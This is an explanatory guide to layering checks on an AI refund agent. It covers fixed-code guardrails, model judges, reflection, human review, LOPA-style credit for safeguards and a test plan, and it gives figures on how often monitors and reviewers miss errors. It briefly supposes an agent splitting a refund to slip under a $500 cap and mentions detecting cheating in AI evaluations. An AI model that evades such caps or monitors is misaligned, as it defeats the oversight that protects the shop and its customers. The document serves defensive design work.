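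Whether a check reduces errors depends partly on how people respond to it. Suppose staff catch a share h₀ of bad refund decisions before the shop adds an evaluator. The evaluator misses a share m, and staff catch a share h₁ of the errors that pass it. Fewer bad decisions go out only if

m(1 − h₁) < 1 − h₀

If staff used to catch half of the bad decisions, an evaluator that misses 20% of them helps even if staff stop checking altogether. If the evaluator misses 60%, staff still have to catch more than a sixth of the errors that pass it for the combination to do better than staff did alone. That may be difficult, because those errors are likely to be harder to spot and staff may trust a decision marked "verified".

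A rejection also has to change what happens next. It doesn't prevent any loss if the harness accepts the action after three refusals or sends it to a supervisor who never reads it.

Finally, builders need to estimate what the check misses. When AISI used a model to detect cheating in its own evaluations, it tested the detector on examples that people had identified and reported the detector's counts as lower bounds. If the shop's evaluator misses 20% of bad decisions and flags 80, the shop should assume there were about 100. It should also label each pass with what the evaluator actually checked, such as "amount matches the order record", so staff know what still needs their attention.

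## How should one choose an architecture for a high-stakes task?

The shop should start from the losses it most needs to prevent, and add a layer only where its existing controls don't address one of them. The six steps below begin with controls that make a harm impossible and end with those that depend on someone's judgement, so that fewer harms are left for the less reliable controls to catch.

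### 1. List the harmful outcomes

For each outcome, the shop records the cost, the likely causes, how someone would notice it and whether it can be undone. This is a small version of failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that Pan and colleagues adapt to AI.

| Outcome | Can the shop undo it? | First control |
|---|---|---|
| Refund exceeds the price paid | Usually | Compare the amount with the order |
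| Refund goes to a fraudster's account | Rarely | Pay only to the original card |
| Customer records deleted | Not without a backup | Give the agent no permission to delete |
| Customer owed a refund gets nothing | Yes, if someone notices | Compare requests with outcomes every day |

An action that could cause irreversible harm needs a check before it is carried out. The shop should be sceptical of any "yes" in this column, because restoring a database doesn't reverse a payment or unsend an email.

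The list fails if it leaves out a harm, and some harms come from a series of actions that each look normal. For example, an agent could split a $900 refund into two payments that both fall below the $500 limit.

### 2. Restrict what the agent can do

An action the agent can't take needs no check. The refund tool can reject any destination except the original card and cap the total refunded per order, so the agent can't get around the cap by splitting a refund into smaller payments. The tool or payment service must enforce these limits itself, where the agent can't change them.

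Restrictions fail when people loosen them to get work done. Anthropic describes sandboxing a coding agent as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and Anthropic found that many of these rules allowed almost anything.

### 3. Use fixed code wherever the truth can be looked up

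A database lookup doesn't share the model's misreadings, but it can only check facts that are on record. Zhang describes a query that matches 343 rows but returns only the first 100. If the database also returns the total, fixed code can reject an agent's claim that there are 100. Without the total, even a very capable agent can't detect what is missing. The shop may therefore have to change its order system to return the sale terms and any earlier refunds before it can check them.

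Zhang recommends checking at the points where the agent states a result, takes an irreversible action or saves something for later use. The last check is easy to overlook, but a wrong note that a customer is "entitled to a full refund" could mislead the agent in every later conversation.

These checks fail when the record is out of date or no rule covers the case. They also can't establish what a customer meant by "the blue one".

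### 4. Add a reviewer with different evidence

A lookup cannot determine whether a photograph shows a torn seam or ordinary wear. A second model can help, especially if it receives the photograph and delivery record instead of the agent's summary. Pan and colleagues warn that a stage that receives no new relevant information only reprocesses what earlier stages had, and may lose details.

A longer account from the agent doesn't necessarily help a reviewer judge its work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that longer records of the agent's work raised model reviewers' false alarms on correct work by 21 percentage points, though they didn't make the reviewers miss more planted errors. The reviewers could always see the evidence of each error, so the result may not hold when that evidence is hidden.

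A reviewer can also do worse on unfamiliar material. Zhang cites a drop in AUROC from about 0.78 to 0.66 when trained checkers of database queries were applied to databases with an unfamiliar structure.

### 5. Use reflection where there is outside feedback

Reflection works best when a failed check gives the agent a fact it didn't have, so rejections from steps 3 and 4 should feed a block-and-revise loop.

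Retries also give a bad refund more chances to get through. If a judge misses 10% of bad proposals and the agent submits three different bad ones, the chance that at least one passes is 27%, assuming independent errors. After two or three rejections, the harness should stop and hold the case.

### 6. Decide what to withhold or escalate

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends automatic handling for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for irreversible, novel or low-confidence ones. Reviewers also need the authority to stop the agent. If no reviewer is available, a refund that needs review should wait.

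Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. The shop should compare agents by the staff time they need to reach its reliability target.

Reviewers should also examine some cases that no check has flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food-assistance payments. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target, and adding ordinary review of other cases raised that number to 25. Even when AI flagged all the errors it was able to detect, adding ordinary review raised the number from 21 to 27, because there were other kinds of error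 that the AI could not flag.

Human review fails when cases arrive faster than staff can handle them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that if AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

### When does a safeguard earn credit?

Chemical plants face the same problem of deciding how much each safeguard adds. Their engineers often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which supports the process-safety standard IEC 61511. They estimate how often something starts to go wrong, multiply by each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD), and compare the result with a target:

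frequency of harm = frequency of initiating event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

If a tank's level control fails once in ten years, an alarm fails one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred, the tank overflows about once in 10,000 years.

The multiplication is valid only if each credited safeguard is independent of the initiating event and of every other credited layer. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes mistakes that British regulators found in studies of fuel depots after the Buncefield explosion of December 2005, which followed the overfilling of a petrol tank. An alarm cannot be credited if it relies on the gauge whose failure caused the overfill. Two alarms that need the same operator or valve are not strictly independent. IEC 61511 allows an exception if the shared part is very unlikely to fail compared with the rest, but Chambers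 and Pearson consider that hard to demonstrate.

A layer must also perform its whole function. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, summarises this as "detect – think – do" and requires documented evidence for each part. The consultancy Primatech notes that a safeguard may qualify for credit in one hazard scenario but not in another.

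Much of this transfers to the refund agent:

- Reflection earns no credit against a misreading by the model that is reflecting, because that misreading is the initiating event.
- An evaluator that only writes a warning earns none, because nothing stops the payment.
- The $500 rule earns credit against a $5,000 refund but not against a wrongly approved $144.
- Two judges that read the same incomplete order record count as one layer against errors caused by the missing fact.

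LOPA's all-or-nothing credit transfers less well to AI agents. In Yang's tests, adding a second judge halved the miss rate even though the two judges shared many misses, but strict LOPA would give the second judge no credit. LOPA could also give too much credit to a rule layer and a judge, which appear independent but shared more misses on commands that another team had collected.

Chambers considers LOPA poorly suited to complex systems with many dependent failures, which fairly describes an agent and its model-based checks. The shop can use LOPA's questions to design its layers, but it should measure how often all the layers miss the same case before relying on them.

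### How many errors do people catch?

Human review is a less reliable independent layer than it looks. A person shares no code or training data with the agent, but people who review AI work miss far more than one error in 1,000. Chambers and Pearson report that some fuel depots assumed their operators would err only once in 1,000 times, a rate that the regulator's specialists considered very low without strong evidence.

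In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with basic to advanced Python skills oversaw a coding agent. In 71 tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of these tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Specialists do not necessarily do much better. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the errors planted in AI assessments of teaching videos and objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

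Wrong advice can also leave reviewers worse off than no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar effect among 223 health professionals, and that the AI's explanations do not reliably prevent it.

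Workload makes this worse. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the share who stopped a dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. These testers would also have added little as a second layer. Anthropic's automated check missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the check's. Together, the check and the testers missed 10.4% of the commands, compared with 11.0% for the check alone. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also weren't protecting their own projects, so a shop's staff may well do better.

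*Flow-by-Flow* adds that human inspectors miss a larger share of rare errors. A better agent can therefore make its reviewers less effective.

Less is known about what raises the catch rate. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. The feedback may have helped, but so may the practice. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

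A clearer display saves reviewers time but may not help them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

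Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses, but these proposals are untested. The paper also cites evidence that people agree with an AI more readily if they see its decision before forming their own. For the most expensive refunds, staff could therefore decide from the order and photographs before seeing the agent's proposal.

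*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that most research on human oversight predates agents that work for long periods. The shop should therefore measure how often its own reviewers catch errors instead of relying on the rates in these studies.

### A worked example with 10,000 refunds

Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 refunds, of which 200 are harmful. Yang measured miss rates of 10.5% for one judge, 5.2% for two judges together, and 1.25% for a rule layer and one judge together. These rates come from other kinds of agent action, so applying them to refunds only illustrates the method.

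For false alarms, assume each check alone rejects 4% of good refunds. The two judges' false alarms have a correlation of 0.3, and the rule layer's are independent of the judge's. Staff spend ten minutes on each withheld refund.

| Checks | Harmful refunds released | Good refunds withheld | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| One judge | 21 | 392 | 95 |
| Two judges | 10.4 | 655 | 141 |
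| Rule layer and one judge | 2.5 | 768 | 161 |
| Rule layer and one judge, unfamiliar cases | 11.1 | 768 | 160 |

Adding the rule layer instead of a second judge stops about eight more harmful refunds but withholds 113 more good ones. At the earlier price of $6 per false alarm, those 113 cost $678, so the rule layer is the better choice if a harmful refund costs more than about $86. Including the second judge's fees lowers that threshold. If sampling error is the only source of uncertainty, two judges release roughly 7 to 15 harmful refunds, and the rule layer with one judge releases roughly 1 to 5.

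The last row uses the rule layer's 52.9% miss rate on actions its rules were not written for. If the judge still misses 10.5% of these and the errors are independent, 5.6% get past both, and the combination is no longer better than two judges. If only a fifth of the harmful refunds are of this kind, about four get through.

The judge may also do worse on unfamiliar cases. On the other team's commands, the rule layer missed 77% and the best judge missed 60%. At those rates, the two checks together would release 92 of the 200 harmful refunds, even if their errors were independent. A refund type that no rule covers should therefore go to a person, at least until the shop has tested its checks on that type.

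These totals also assume that staff never approve a harmful refund that was withheld. If staff caught only 44% of these, like the experts in *EduPanel*, they would pay another 111, and the total with the rule layer and one judge would rise from 2.5 to about 113. To keep the total below ten, staff would have to catch more than 96%. They should do better than people searching for rare errors, because a fifth of the withheld refunds are harmful and staff see why each one was withheld. Still, when a rule is enough to decide the case, such as when a refund is larger than the price paid, the harness should refuse the payment without letting staff approve it.

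### A test plan

Before release, the shop can test its chosen design as follows.

1. **Collect the agent's own errors.** Let the agent propose refunds while staff still make every decision, and have staff label the proposals without seeing the checks' verdicts. Add invented cases for harms too rare to appear, and report those results separately.
2. **Test every combination of layers.** Run every guardrail and evaluator on every saved proposal, even if another check has already rejected it. One set of verdicts then gives the miss and false alarm rates for any combination. Reflection and block-and-revise change what the agent does, so they need live runs on the same requests with each layer on and off, which also allows the interaction test described earlier.
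3. **Repeat the runs.** Run each request at least five times and report how often all the attempts succeed. Repeat the judges' verdicts too, since they can change between runs.
4. **Count the joint misses.** Record how many harmful proposals passed every check, separately for familiar and unfamiliar types, and read each one to find the missing evidence. Even 300 harmful cases with no joint miss would be compatible with a true rate of 1%.
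5. **Measure yield and cost.** For each combination, report correct refunds completed, harmful refunds paid, false alarms, staff time, delay and model fees. Set the pass marks before seeing the results, as Zhang recommends.
6. **Break things on purpose.** Make the payment service time out, supply an outdated order record and switch off a check, then confirm that the harness holds the refund. Put known bad refunds into the staff queue at its normal pace. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests comparing the catch rate with what reviewers achieve when they have enough time.
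7. **Retest after changes.** AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, lists management of change among the core attributes of a protection layer. If the shop replaces a judge, it can run the new one on the saved proposals. If it replaces the agent's model, it has to collect new errors, because the saved ones only show which of the old model's mistakes the checks can catch. Providers sometimes change a hosted model without changing its name, so the shop should also run a small fixed set of cases every week.
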